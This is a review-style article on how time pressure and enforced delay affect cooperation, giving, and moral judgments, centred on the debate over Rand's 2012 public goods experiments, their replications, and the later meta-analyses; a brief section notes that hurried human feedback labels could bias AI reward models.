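# Effects of time pressure and enforced delay on moral and social judgments

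## How experiments speed up or slow down a judgment

Psychologists and economists use time pressure and enforced delay to control how long a person takes over a decision. Time pressure means the person must answer within a short limit, often 10 seconds, while enforced delay means they can't answer until a set time has passed. Researchers have applied both methods to moral and social judgments, such as whether to share money with strangers, whether to lie for profit, or whether it is acceptable to harm one person to save several. They want to know whether first reactions differ from the views people reach after some thought, and in which direction. The answer also matters for artificial intelligence, because developers train AI systems partly on human judgments, which people may give quickly.

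### The dual-process idea

Most of these experiments start from a dual-process model, which explains judgments by two kinds of mental processing. Intuitive processing, which some authors call Type 1, is quick and takes little effort. Deliberative processing, or Type 2, is slower, takes more effort, and relies on working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they use it. A well-known puzzle illustrates the difference. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents, which most people need a moment to work out.

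In the classic version of the theory, intuition supplies a default answer and deliberation sometimes overrides it. Experiments therefore impose deadlines, which should cut deliberation short and leave mainly the default, or waits, which should give people time to deliberate. Capraro (2019), in the review *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, assumes only that deadlines make intuitive answers more common across a group of people and that waits make deliberate ones more common. He does not define intuition by speed or require an intuitive answer to always form before a deliberate one. This weaker assumption also fits a newer version of the theory, in which a tempting intuition and a logically sound one arise together and deliberation settles the conflict between them. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that critical assumptions of the popular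 fast-and-slow models are poorly conceived.

For moral and social questions, the theory also needs a claim about the default answer, because distinguishing two kinds of processing doesn't show whether a quick reaction will be generous or selfish. Horowitz and Michalaki, in *Social Heuristics Hypothesis*, describe one such claim, that people cooperate by default because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life. Another, from the psychologist Joshua Greene's model of moral judgment, links quick emotional reactions to the refusal to do harm.

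### The games and the dilemmas

Economists' standard tool for studying cooperation in groups is the public goods game, played for small sums of real money. Each player decides how much to put into a pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the players, whatever each put in. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, had students in 21 laboratories play a typical version in groups of four, without knowing which people in the room were in their group. Each player received $4, and the experimenter doubled the pot. If all four give everything, the pot of $16 becomes $32 and each player leaves with $8. If three give everything and one keeps her $4, the pot of $12 becomes $24 and pays $6 to each player, so she leaves with $10 and the others with $6.

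Capraro gives the general form. A player who starts with *e* and contributes *cᵢ* to the pot of a group of *n* earns

*e* − *cᵢ* + *m*(*c*₁ + … + *cₙ*),

where *m* is the amount that each player gets back for every dollar in the pot. In the $4 game *m* is 0.5. Because *m* is below 1, a player who contributes a dollar gets only 50 cents of it back, so a player who cares only about money should give nothing. Because *m* is above 1/*n*, here one quarter, the group as a whole gains from every contribution. The players meet once and anonymously, which removes any hope of earning a good reputation. The prisoner's dilemma sets up the same conflict between two people who each choose to cooperate or defect: both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, yet each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

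The dictator game is a simpler measure of giving. One player receives a sum of money and decides how much, if any, to give to another person, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other, the responder, can reject it, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who rejects a low offer therefore gives up money to punish the proposer.

A sacrificial dilemma is a story in which harming one person would save several others. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Researchers call it a consequentialist answer when someone accepts the harm because it saves more people, and a deontological answer when someone rejects the harm because it breaks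 a moral rule.

### Time pressure, enforced delay and free response

In Bouwmeester and colleagues' experiment, both groups read the same rules of the game. Their instructions differed only on the next screen, where they chose a contribution. One group read "You must make your decision in less than 10 seconds!" above a clock that counted down. The other group read that they should consider the decision carefully and think for at least 10 seconds, and their clock counted up. The instructions therefore emphasized speed to one group and care to the other, so in principle either the clock or the wording could affect the answers.

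A delay is also easier to enforce than a deadline, because software can block an early answer but cannot make anyone answer sooner. Among the students in the 21 laboratories, 92.5% kept to the delay and only 34.1% met the deadline. Discarding the late answers removes slow people from only the time-pressure group, so the groups no longer match. Keeping those answers leaves a "time pressure" group in which most people took longer than 10 seconds. Practice helps people meet a deadline. In *Deliberation erodes cooperative behavior*, Everett, Ingbretsen and colleagues trained participants on the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma beforehand, and only nine people then missed a 15-second deadline.

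Capraro raises two more difficulties. The clock usually starts on the decision screen, because a deadline on the instructions would stop people from understanding the task, so participants can begin to deliberate while they read. A limit of 5 or 10 seconds is also long compared with the time first impulses take to form, so an answer given after nine seconds may already involve some deliberation.

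Many studies have compared time pressure only with enforced delay. Without a free-response condition, in which people have no time rule, it is unclear whether a difference comes from the pressure, the delay or both. Suppose 60% of people cooperate under pressure and 50% after a delay. If 50% would cooperate in free response, pressure raised cooperation and the delay had no effect. If 60% would, the delay lowered cooperation and pressure had no effect. Any figure in between would mean that both had some effect. The experiment by Bouwmeester and colleagues, like the one it repeated, had no free-response group.

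Everett and colleagues assigned 1,140 Americans to play an online prisoner's dilemma within 15 seconds, after at least 15 seconds, or with no time rule (free response). Cooperation was 63% under pressure, 57% with free response and 49% after the delay. The difference between pressure and delay was statistically clear. Everett and colleagues conclude that the delay lowered cooperation more than the pressure raised it, because the free-response group differed marginally from the delay group and not significantly from the pressure group. But those differences, eight points and six points, are hard to distinguish in an experiment of this size. A technical fault also lost the free-response group's response times, so nobody knows how long those people took. In a pilot study, people with no time rule took a median of 17 seconds, compared with 9 seconds in the main experiment's pressure group and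 23 in its delay group.

The right comparison depends on the question. To learn whether people would change their everyday judgments if they thought longer, researchers need to compare free responses with delayed ones, because people seldom make everyday judgments under a time limit.

Researchers also use techniques that don't change how long people have to decide. Cognitive load occupies working memory with a side task, such as remembering a pattern of dots, while the person decides. Depletion uses a demanding task beforehand that is meant to wear down self-control, although researchers dispute whether the effect exists. In induction, researchers tell people to trust feeling or reason, or prime them to do so by having them write about a time when one of the two served them well.

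### Whether a time rule changes how people think

Response times show whether people answered sooner or later, but not whether they thought differently. Researchers test this with a manipulation check, a separate measurement of whether the time rule affected thinking as intended. The most common measure is the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles such as the bat-and-ball problem. Researchers treat a correct answer as a sign of deliberation and the tempting wrong answer as a sign of intuition. Any other wrong answer, such as one cent for the ball, looks more like confusion or a guess.

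*How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research* (Isler and Yilmaz, 2022) reports the largest comparison of techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 3,667 British adults to 18 conditions and gave everyone five reasoning questions, three of them from the Cognitive Reflection Test. The table shows the conditions that controlled response time, with averages calculated from the distribution of scores in each group. The last column shows how many people gave at least one wrong answer other than the tempting one on the three Cognitive Reflection Test questions.

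| Condition | Median time for all five questions | Average number correct | People with a non-tempting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free response (two control groups) | 87 and 93 s | 2.2 | 20% |
| 5-second limit per question | 37 s | 1.5 | 35% |
| 10-second limit per question | 44 s | 1.6 | 33% |
| 10-second wait per question | 100 s | 2.2 | 22% |
| 20-second wait per question | 139 s | 2.3 | 20% |

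Time pressure clearly reduced deliberation. It led people to give more of the tempting wrong answers, as the theory predicts, but part of its effect was to cause ordinary mistakes. The enforced waits produced no measurable improvement. The 10-second wait barely slowed anyone down, because people in the control groups already spent about 18 seconds on each question. The 20-second wait did slow people down, but they still scored no better. Each group had about 200 people, enough to detect an improvement as large as the drop caused by the deadlines. *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, by Yilmaz and Isler, reports that time delay also failed in an earlier online experiment with 1,748 people. In both experiments, people did reason better after a short training in common thinking errors or when they had to justify each answer in writing. Isler and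 Yilmaz suggest that the groups given brief delays in past studies were in effect only control groups.

A longer wait may improve accuracy more than a short one. In *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024) gave 598 people six puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer, with a 30-second limit, a 60-second wait or no time rule. Their regression coefficients imply that people answered about 43% of the puzzles correctly with no time rule, 36% under the limit and 49% after the wait. The limit barely changed the share of tempting wrong answers, which was about 43% with no time rule and 44% under the limit. Other wrong answers rose from 14% to 20%, which accounts for nearly all of the drop in correct answers. Bilancini and colleagues suggest that the limit may have confused people without making them more intuitive, or that the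 tempting answers may be a poor measure of intuition.

Bilancini and colleagues' evidence that waiting helps is weaker than their headline result suggests. Their strongest results come from tests that count one person's six answers as if six people had given them. When they compared each person's total score, the gain from the wait over free response narrowly missed the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.060), and so did the loss from the deadline (p = 0.063). The difference between the wait and the deadline remained significant, as did the rise in non-tempting errors under the deadline. A minute's wait therefore probably helps a little with puzzles of this sort, while 10 or 20 seconds apparently do not.

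Some researchers skip the puzzles and ask participants how much they relied on reason or gut feeling. This is risky because the answers may not match how well people reason. In Isler and Yilmaz's experiment, people told to use reason reported far more reasoning than the controls but got no more questions right. People who had to hold a dot pattern in memory reasoned worse than the controls but didn't report any difference. For time pressure, the reports and scores agreed.

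Even a good check on puzzles applies to moral and social questions only by analogy. Extra thought can improve scores on puzzles because they have correct answers, but there is no correct amount to give a stranger. Isler and Yilmaz warn that the strength of a technique probably depends on the task. The cooperation figures of Everett and colleagues give this some support, since a 15-second delay seemed to shift choices in their game, although waits of similar length did not change reasoning scores.

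### Feedback labels and reward models

AI developers collect large numbers of feedback labels, each recording one person's judgment of an AI system's output, usually a choice of the better of two responses to the same request. They use these labels to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people will prefer, and then adjust the AI system so that its responses score highly on that prediction. Labelling in haste could matter in two ways. It could make people's choices less consistent without favouring either side, which adds noise, much of which averages out over more labels. It could also bias people towards one kind of response, such as the more confident or more agreeable one. Collecting more labels in the same way would not remove this bias, and the reward model would pass it on to the AI system.

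## Do people cooperate more when they must decide quickly?

In an influential 2012 paper, *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, Rand, Greene and Nowak reported that public goods game players who had to decide within 10 seconds put more money into the shared pot than players who had to wait. They concluded that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them more selfish. Five years later, 21 laboratories published a joint replication of one of the experiments and reported that students under time pressure gave no more than students who had to wait. The result was inconclusive, because two thirds of the students under time pressure missed the deadline.

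### The social heuristics hypothesis

Rand and his colleagues explain the claimed effect with the social heuristics hypothesis. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that people apply without working out the best answer each time. Rand and Kraft-Todd (2014), in *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality*, start from the idea that cooperating usually benefits people in daily life, because they deal with the same neighbours and colleagues repeatedly, they have reputations to keep, and others may punish them if they cheat. According to the hypothesis, people make a habit of whatever works for them, and in an unfamiliar situation they fall back on the habit first. A student playing an anonymous game will therefore feel inclined to contribute, even though none of the usual rewards apply. If she has time to think, she will notice that contributing costs her money, and she will contribute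 less.

The step about habits has better support than the step about deliberation. Rand and Kraft-Todd cite an experiment by Peysakhovich and Rand in which people first played either long repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where cooperation pays, or short ones, where it doesn't. That experience changed how people behaved in later anonymous one-off games, but only among those who relied on heuristics. The step about deliberation depends on people thinking about their own earnings when they deliberate, but they might equally think about fairness or how much the group stands to gain. In the 21 laboratories, students who had to wait still gave between 50% and 80% of their money on average, depending on the laboratory, so time to think did not lead them to keep everything.

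Under the hypothesis, people's first impulses can differ, but deliberation pushes everyone towards keeping the money. Time pressure should therefore raise average contributions or leave them unchanged. The size of the rise depends on how many people have cooperative habits, how many of them the deadline stops from deliberating, and how much more those people give as a result. For example, if 60% of a group have such habits, the deadline stops half of them from deliberating, and each of those gives 20 percentage points more, the group's average rises by 0.6 × 0.5 × 20 = 6 percentage points.

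In some circumstances the hypothesis predicts no effect. People who live among others who rarely cooperate learn that cooperating doesn't benefit them, so they keep the money by habit, and time to think doesn't change their choice. People who have often played one-off games in experiments may have unlearned the cooperative habit, or at least become wary of it. And if the rules make contributing the best choice for the player as well as for the group, habit and deliberation both lead people to contribute. These exceptions give researchers more to test, but they also make the hypothesis harder to refute, because a defender can blame a null result on experienced or distrustful players. An experiment can rule out that explanation only if it also measures experience and trust.

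### The original experiments

The 2012 article reported ten experiments. In the correlational ones, the researchers recorded how long people took to decide and found that those who decided faster gave more. In one of these, Study 10, the pattern held among people who trusted others highly but not among those with little trust, as the hypothesis predicts. These correlations don't show that deciding quickly made people more generous, and response time is a poor sign of intuition because people also decide quickly when they find a choice easy. Study 9 instead used a writing exercise to encourage either intuition or deliberation. The intuition group cooperated more, but only among people who were new to such games.

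Studies 6 and 7 tested the causal claim by having people play the four-person public goods game with either a 10-second limit or a 10-second wait. Study 6 recruited its players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and Study 7 used college students in a laboratory. Many people broke the time rule, including 48% of those under time pressure in Study 6, who answered too late. Rand, Greene and Nowak ran a compliant-only analysis, which left out everyone who answered too late under pressure or too soon in the delay group. In Study 7, the remaining players contributed an average of 58% of the money under pressure and 42% after the delay, a difference of 15.3 percentage points before rounding.

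The alternative is an intent-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone in the groups they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they kept to the time rule. When Bouwmeester and colleagues reanalyzed Study 7 this way, they found 49.4% under pressure and 40.8% after the delay. The difference shrinks to 8.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to 19.0, so true effects from slightly negative to very large and positive fit the data reasonably well. With everyone included, Study 7 on its own could not show that time pressure had any effect.

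### The first failed replications

In *Intuition and cooperation reconsidered*, Tinghög, Andersson, Bonn and colleagues (2013) reported five experiments with about 2,500 people in three countries, none of which confirmed the earlier finding that people cooperate more when they must decide quickly. They called the original result an artefact of excluding the half of participants who did not respond in time.

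*Rand et al. reply* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2013) argued that a reanalysis of Studies 6 and 7 showed a real effect. Neither experiment showed a statistically significant difference on its own when all participants were included, but the two combined did. The reply also cited a pooled analysis of fifteen studies. Rand later estimated the combined effect in the two experiments at 6.0 points, with an interval from 1.1 to 10.9. The claim therefore did not depend entirely on excluding participants, but the remaining effect was much smaller than the published one, and the lower limit of its interval was close to zero.

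In 2014 Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester also reported no difference in cooperation between time pressure and delay. All their participants said they had never played such a game, which should have favoured the hypothesis. Rand and Kraft-Todd doubt those answers because the study said at the outset that only newcomers could take part, which gave experienced people a reason to hide their experience.

### The 21-laboratory replication

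Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester then proposed a registered replication of Study 7, in which the laboratories fixed their methods in advance and reported their results whatever the outcome. Rand supplied the original materials and advised on the design. At his suggestion, the organisers added on-screen clocks, which the original study lacked. The 21 laboratories were in 12 countries, and many were run by specialists in decision making or economic games. The analysis covered 3,596 people aged 18 to 34.

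In the main intent-to-treat analysis, planned in advance, students under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than students in the delay group, with an interval from −2.60 to 1.86. Results from individual laboratories ranged from 9.4 points less to 7.9 points more, but chance alone would produce about that much spread among samples of this size, so there was no sign of an effect that existed in some places and not in others.

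However, 65.9% of the time-pressure group had missed the deadline. The organisers had planned to also run the original article's analysis of only those who complied if more than 10% of people broke the rules. This analysis gave a difference of 10.37 points, smaller than the original 15.31 but clearly positive.

In a published response, *Reflections on the Time-Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*, Rand (2017) counted this as a successful replication of the original finding. It was one in the narrow sense that the same analysis produced a similar result. But the original article made a causal claim, and a result that recurs when researchers exclude the same kind of participants may be due entirely to those exclusions.

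### How dropping late answers can create a difference

In an invented example, 34 of 100 people are quick by temperament and give 70% of their money on average, while the other 66 are slow and give 56%. The average for all 100 is about 61%. Two such groups are tested, one under time pressure and one with an enforced delay, and neither rule changes what anyone gives. Both groups average 61%, so an intent-to-treat analysis correctly finds no difference. A compliant-only analysis drops the 66 slow people from the pressure group because they missed the deadline, but keeps them in the delay group, where being slow breaks no rule. It therefore compares 70% with 61%, and time pressure appears to have raised contributions by 9 percentage points.

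Leaving out late answers creates a false difference only if slow and quick people give different amounts. There was reason to expect this here, because slower people gave less in the original article's correlational studies.

The Copenhagen laboratory's figures look much like the invented ones. The 107 students under time pressure gave 53.5% on average, and the 109 in the delay group gave 61.0%. Only 42 of the 107 had met the deadline. They gave 73.3%, while the 100 students who had waited as instructed gave 60.0%. Leaving out the students who did not comply therefore moved the time-pressure group from 7.5 points below the delay group to 13.3 points above it. The 65 late students must have given about 41% on average.

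### Whether missed deadlines hid a real effect

Rand's main objection is that the intent-to-treat analysis dilutes the effect. If two thirds of the pressure group did not decide under pressure, their answers pull the group's average towards that of the delay group. If nobody obeyed either instruction, the analysis would find no effect even if deciding under time pressure had a large one. Bouwmeester and colleagues accept this point in principle.

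Rand calculated how large the true effect could be, given that most students under time pressure missed the deadline. If time pressure affected only the 34.1% who met the deadline, the measured difference is 34.1% of the true one. Dividing the top of the measured interval, 1.86, by 0.341 gives 5.45, so the data are compatible with a true effect of up to 5.45 points. This calculation overlooks the 7.5% of the delay group who answered early. The share of people answering within 10 seconds was 7.5% under delay and 34.1% under time pressure, a difference of 26.6 percentage points. Dividing 1.86 by 0.266 instead raises the upper limit to about 7 points.

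The replication could therefore have missed a modest real effect, but dilution alone could not have hidden a true effect of 10 points. An effect that large would have produced a measured difference of at least 2.8 points (0.266 × 10.37), above the top of the interval. For the compliant-only figure to be right, time pressure would also have had to make the late students less generous, by about 6 points on average, cancelling the increase among the others.

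Rand suggests how that might have happened. The clock he had recommended showed late students that they had failed, but the page still accepted their answers. They may have thought that their choice no longer counted and answered at random, or the surprise may have made them deliberate, which the deadline was meant to prevent. They may also have been annoyed with the experimenter. Rand acknowledges that he thought of these possibilities after seeing the results. Bouwmeester and colleagues reply that, under the social heuristics hypothesis, the late students would have had to deliberate even more than people who were told to stop and think. That is possible, but nobody has shown it, and selection alone explains the same results.

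The decision times also count against the idea that late students were untreated. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the average time under pressure was between 11.5 and 15.3 seconds, compared with 22 to 34 seconds in the delay group. The exception was a laboratory in India, where both groups took over 40 seconds, and leaving it out did not change the overall pattern. Most late students missed the deadline by a few seconds and still decided in about half the time that the delay group took. If deliberation decreases gradually as people have less time, a difference this large should have had some effect on contributions. The hypothesis could still hold if 13 seconds is enough time to deliberate and 8 seconds, which is about how long the students who met the deadline took, is not. But it would be odd for five seconds to matter that much when the much longer delay had no further effect.

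Rand offers two analyses against selection, both of which he designed after seeing the results. One uses students' questionnaire answers about their trust in others, their experience and their understanding of the game. If the students who met the deadline were more cooperative people, adjusting for these traits should shrink the compliant-only difference. The difference did not shrink, and was 11.8 points after the adjustment. Rand notes that the students may have differed in ways that the questionnaires did not capture. His models also accounted on average for 94% of the variation in contributions among the students under pressure in each laboratory. Each laboratory had only about 85 such students, and the models were flexible enough to fit almost any pattern, so they were probably fitting chance variation in the data. This analysis is therefore weak evidence that selection played no part.

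Rand's other analysis compares laboratories. If late students merely dilute a real effect, dropping them should increase the difference between the groups more in laboratories where the intent-to-treat difference is larger. Rand found a correlation of 0.36 in this direction, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). When he instead deliberately dropped ungenerous people from the pressure group and generous people from the delay group, the correlation was −0.56. He takes the contrast as evidence that dropping late students is not the same as dropping selfish ones. But the selection account requires only that slow people tend to give somewhat less, a much weaker condition than the one Rand simulated.

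### An experiment in which most people met the deadline

A better way to avoid the argument is to run the experiment so that hardly anyone breaks the rules, because the two analyses then give nearly the same answer. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018) did this in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, with 935 British adults recruited online. They based their experiment on Study 6 and gave each player 40 pence. Before explaining the game, they had everyone practise with the on-screen slider for entering a contribution, so that nobody under pressure would lose time learning to use it. They also warned people that anyone who broke the time rule would lose the extra earnings from the task. The warning stayed on the screen for a fixed 15 seconds, long enough to read it but with little time left to think about the decision.

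Compliance rose to 90.0% under pressure and 92.7% in the delay group. Decisions took an average of 6.9 seconds under pressure and 32.9 seconds with the delay, a much larger difference than in the student laboratories.

Isler and colleagues also varied the instructions. One third of the participants read the original study's short text, and another third read a long text with formulas and worked calculations, as economists often use. The rest read the short text with its examples replaced by an on-screen calculator, where they could try different contributions and see what everyone would earn. Isler and colleagues expected time pressure to raise contributions with the short text and with the calculator, but not with the long text, because its analytical style might make everyone think more reflectively.

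With the short text, people under pressure gave 7.44 points more on average than people who had to wait. The interval, from −0.22 to 15.10, just includes zero. Isler and colleagues call the effect statistically significant based on a rank test (p = 0.025), which compares the order of people's contributions instead of their averages. Excluding the few people who broke the rule barely changed the result, though it had greatly changed the results of the earlier experiments.

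| Experiment | Difference with everyone included (95% interval) | Difference among people who kept the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rand, Greene and Nowak, Study 7 | 8.6 points (−1.8 to 19.0) | 15.3 points |
| Bouwmeester and colleagues, 21 laboratories | −0.4 points (−2.6 to 1.9) | 10.4 points |
| Isler and colleagues, short instructions | 7.4 points (−0.2 to 15.1) | 7.1 points |

The other instructions gave weaker results. The difference was 4.75 points with the calculator, which was not statistically significant, and −0.49 with the long text. Isler and colleagues had expected an effect from the short text and the calculator, and they report a combined difference of 6.09 points (0.70 to 11.48) for those two. Averaging all three versions gives about 4 points, with an interval from roughly zero to 8. The choice between these figures depends on how far one accepts the researchers' reason for expecting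 no effect from the long text. That reason is plausible, but the test is a weak one if the positive differences in two versions count for the theory and the result from the third doesn't count against it.

Isler and colleagues describe their result as strong evidence that cooperation is intuitive, and as the first independent evidence from a time-pressure experiment on a social dilemma. "Strong" overstates a difference whose interval touches zero in the version closest to the original. The experiment found a difference of similar size with and without the people who broke the rule, which weakens the case that the whole effect is an artefact. The result is also compatible with those of the 21 laboratories, whose data are consistent with a true effect of up to about 7 points. Together, the two experiments suggest that time pressure raises contributions to a public good by a few percentage points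 at most, and possibly not at all.

Even a real difference of that size would not show that hurrying makes people more cooperative. Like the original experiment, this one had no group that could decide at its own pace, so the long wait may have lowered contributions while the deadline had no effect. The prisoner's dilemma experiment by Everett and colleagues did have such a group, and the results weakly supported this explanation.

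### Experience, trust and understanding

Under the hypothesis, only some people should show the effect, and Rand and Kraft-Todd tested this directly. They had 963 Americans on Mechanical Turk play a public goods game with 40 cents each, under the usual 10-second rules and with an on-screen clock. Only 7.2% broke the time rule, and the analysis included them.

For some players the experimenters multiplied the pot by six instead of two. With four players, each cent contributed then returned 1.5 cents to the contributor, so giving everything was best for both the player and the group. As the hypothesis predicts, the time rules made no detectable difference in this version (p = 0.93). The coefficients imply that a typical player who understood the rules gave about 37 of the 40 cents even after a delay. This makes it unlikely that people who stop to think simply become stingier or avoid extreme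 choices. When thinking does reduce contributions, it is probably because contributing costs the player money.

In the ordinary version, where the pot doubled, the 395 people who understood the game contributed about 1.5 cents less under time pressure, a difference well within the range of chance. Compliance was high, so dilution by noncompliance can't explain the null result. Experience might, because 85% of the sample had taken part in similar studies. Among newcomers with above-average trust in the people around them, pressure raised contributions by 11.7 cents (p = 0.023). This fits the hypothesis, but it rests on a few dozen people at most. The effect, 29% of the money, is also several times larger than in experiments with bigger samples, as one would expect when a small group happens to produce a significant result.

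The replication in 21 laboratories was a larger test of the same idea. When Bouwmeester and colleagues kept only the 2,000 students who had never taken part in anything like the game, those under time pressure contributed 2.19 points less. Students who trusted others more did not respond more to the deadline either. The effect of pressure changed by −0.14 points for each step up the trust scale (interval −1.38 to 1.09). Among newcomers who understood the game and kept to the time rule, the change was −3.30 points per step, which was too imprecise to show a real reversal but did not support the pattern that Rand and Kraft-Todd found. Low compliance in these laboratories would weaken any such pattern, so the failure to find it is not conclusive. However, the replication included many inexperienced and trusting students, so a lack of them can't explain its null result.

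Misunderstanding of the game may also explain the mixed results. Someone who thinks that contributing earns her the most money has no reason to give less after reflection, so a sample with many confused players could hide a real effect. Such confusion is common. Only 43% of the people who read Isler and colleagues' short text could say which contribution was best for the player and which was best for the group. The share was 32% with the long text and 51% with the calculator. In the short-text version, the effect of time pressure was statistically significant only among people who had understood the game. But the estimates for those who had and had not understood it were imprecise and their intervals mostly overlapped, so the effect may differ little between the two groups.

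The economists Goeschl and Lohse also found that the effect of time pressure depended on whether people were confused about the game. Pressure lowered average contributions in part of their sample, and they concluded that deliberation, not intuition, drives cooperation. This challenges the social heuristics hypothesis more seriously than another null result would, because under that hypothesis deliberation can't make people more generous in a game where keeping the money always pays more. In the 21-laboratory replication, 2,304 students answered both questions about the game correctly. Their contributions were 0.64 points lower under time pressure, close to the result for everyone, so confusion doesn't explain why the replication found no effect.

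## What the pooled studies of quick cooperation and giving show

A single experiment with a few hundred people is too small to show whether quick decisions raise cooperation by two or three percentage points. Researchers therefore use meta-analysis, which averages the results of many experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Their estimates of the average increase in cooperation range from about 1 to 6.1 points, even though they draw largely on the same experiments. Most of the difference comes from how they handled data from participants who broke the time rule, and from six experiments that told people to follow their emotions.

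### From six points to two

In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, Rand (2016) pooled 67 studies (17,647 participants) that used time pressure, cognitive load, depletion or induction. Rand separated pure cooperation, where a player in a one-off game always earns more by keeping the money, from strategic cooperation, where a player may earn more by being generous. For instance, the proposer in an ultimatum game may offer half because she expects the responder to reject anything less. Under the social heuristics hypothesis, deliberation should reduce pure cooperation but not strategic cooperation.

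Rand's results matched this prediction. Capraro reports that promoting intuition raised pure cooperation by 6.1 points (95% interval 3.4 to 8.9) and changed strategic cooperation by −0.4 points (−3.0 to 2.1). However, the 6.1-point estimate includes only compliant participants. With everyone included, Rand's average effect was about 4.2 points.

Kvarven and colleagues published an updated meta-analysis in 2020, which Capraro also reviews. They included all participants, whether or not they complied with the time conditions, partly because they had reanalysed data from an earlier paper by Rand and colleagues and found that those who complied differed measurably from those who didn't. They reused 44 of the 51 experiments behind Rand's estimate for pure cooperation and added 36 more with 13,189 participants, including the separate results of the 21 laboratories. They counted only games in which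 people chose once and at the same time. The average effect was 2.19 points (p = 0.005), about half of Rand's figure for all participants.

Even that average of 2 points is a poor guide to the individual experiments. Their estimates ranged from −9 to 32 points, and chance explained only about 38% of the variation. The between-study variance implies that the true effects differed across experiments, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If so, intuition would raise cooperation by 10 points in some experiments and lower it by several points in others.

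### The instruction to follow emotion

Kvarven and colleagues compared the techniques to find the source of this variation. The table shows the rise in cooperation their regression implies for each technique.

| Technique | Estimated rise in cooperation |
|---|---|
| Time pressure | 0.6 points |
| Depletion | 0.4 points |
| Cognitive load | 1.3 points |
| Writing about a past decision (recall induction) | 1.8 points |
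| Other induction | 3.2 points |
| Instruction to rely on emotion over reason | 15.5 points |

For time pressure, the most common technique, the standard error gives an interval from about −0.9 to 2.2 points. Of the other techniques, only emotion instructions have an estimate that differs significantly from the one for time pressure. The estimates for load and depletion are much less precise.

Six experiments, with 7% of the data, used those instructions. When Kvarven and colleagues left them out, the average effect fell to 1 point (p = 0.076), and the share of variation between experiments that chance doesn't explain fell from 62% to 20%. The effect therefore seemed unpredictable largely because the analysis averaged these six experiments with the rest.

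Kvarven and colleagues suspect that such an instruction works so much better than a deadline because of a demand effect, in which participants work out what the researcher expects and oblige. Someone told to use her heart may take it as a request to be kind, while "use your brain" suggests working out what pays best and not being gullible. A person with 10 seconds to decide may guess that the study is about fast and slow decisions, but she can't easily tell which choice the researcher expects. In his own meta-analysis, Rand had raised the same worry about explicit instructions.

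The other possibility is that only the emotion instructions made people decide intuitively. Isler and Yilmaz's comparison of techniques counts against this, because deadlines reduced deliberation in it, while the instruction to use reason changed people's reports but not their scores. This shows that people can go along with an instruction about how to think without thinking any better, though it doesn't prove a demand effect in the cooperation games. The social heuristics hypothesis also didn't predict that an appeal to emotion would have about 25 times the effect of a deadline.

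Results were similar in preregistered studies, whose methods were fixed before data collection. Their pooled effect was 0.79 points and not statistically significant. This group includes the work by the 21 laboratories, the experiment by Everett and colleagues, and a replication by Camerer and colleagues (2018), which repeated part of the original 2012 research using induction instead of a time rule. Capraro lists the replication's result as no effect.

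### How many people it takes to detect one point

An effect of 1 point could still be real. The trouble is that an ordinary experiment has almost no chance of finding it, because people's contributions differ so much. Kvarven and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 40 points, which is realistic when many people give everything or nothing. For two groups of equal size, the total number of participants needed is

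*N* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ*/*δ*)²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation and *δ* is the true effect. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of passing it. With *σ* = 40 and *δ* = 1, the answer is 50,176 people. An effect of 1.8 points, the largest that Kvarven and colleagues found in any of their checks without the emotion experiments, would still need 15,486.

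Smaller experiments also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 1,000 people, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 5 points either way. If the true effect is 1 point, a difference in the expected direction is significant only if it is at least about five times too large. Journals that prefer significant results will then publish mostly large effects, and the effect will appear to shrink in later replications.

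### Rand's reply

Rand answered an early version of this analysis with a larger one, *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation* (2019), which covers 91 experiments. He argued that Kvarven and colleagues had no theoretical reason to leave out several kinds of pure cooperation, such as returning money in a trust game. In this game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter usually triples it, and the receiver decides how much to return. A receiver who returns money in a one-off game gives up money to benefit someone else, just as a contributor to a public good does. Rand also counted two field experiments in which people decided, with or without time to think, whether to return a lost glove. Kvarven and colleagues classed this as altruism because the glove's owner had no way to return the favour.

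| Pooled estimate for pure cooperation | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Rand 2016, people who followed instructions | 6.1 (3.4 to 8.9) |
| Rand 2016, everyone | 4.2 |
| Kvarven and colleagues, everyone | 2.2 (about 0.7 to 3.7) |
| Kvarven and colleagues, without emotion instructions | 1.0 (about −0.1 to 2.1) |
| Rand 2019, everyone | 3.1 (1.5 to 4.7) |
| Rand 2019, without explicit instructions | 1.6 (0.4 to 2.8) |

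The intervals for Kvarven and colleagues are calculated from their p-values, and Capraro gives those for Rand. When both analyses exclude studies that used explicit instructions, their estimates differ by about half a point. Rand reports an effect because the interval lies just above zero, while Kvarven and colleagues report none because theirs just includes zero. For most purposes, it matters more that both put the average effect between 1 and 2 points, well below the 6.1 points that Rand first reported.

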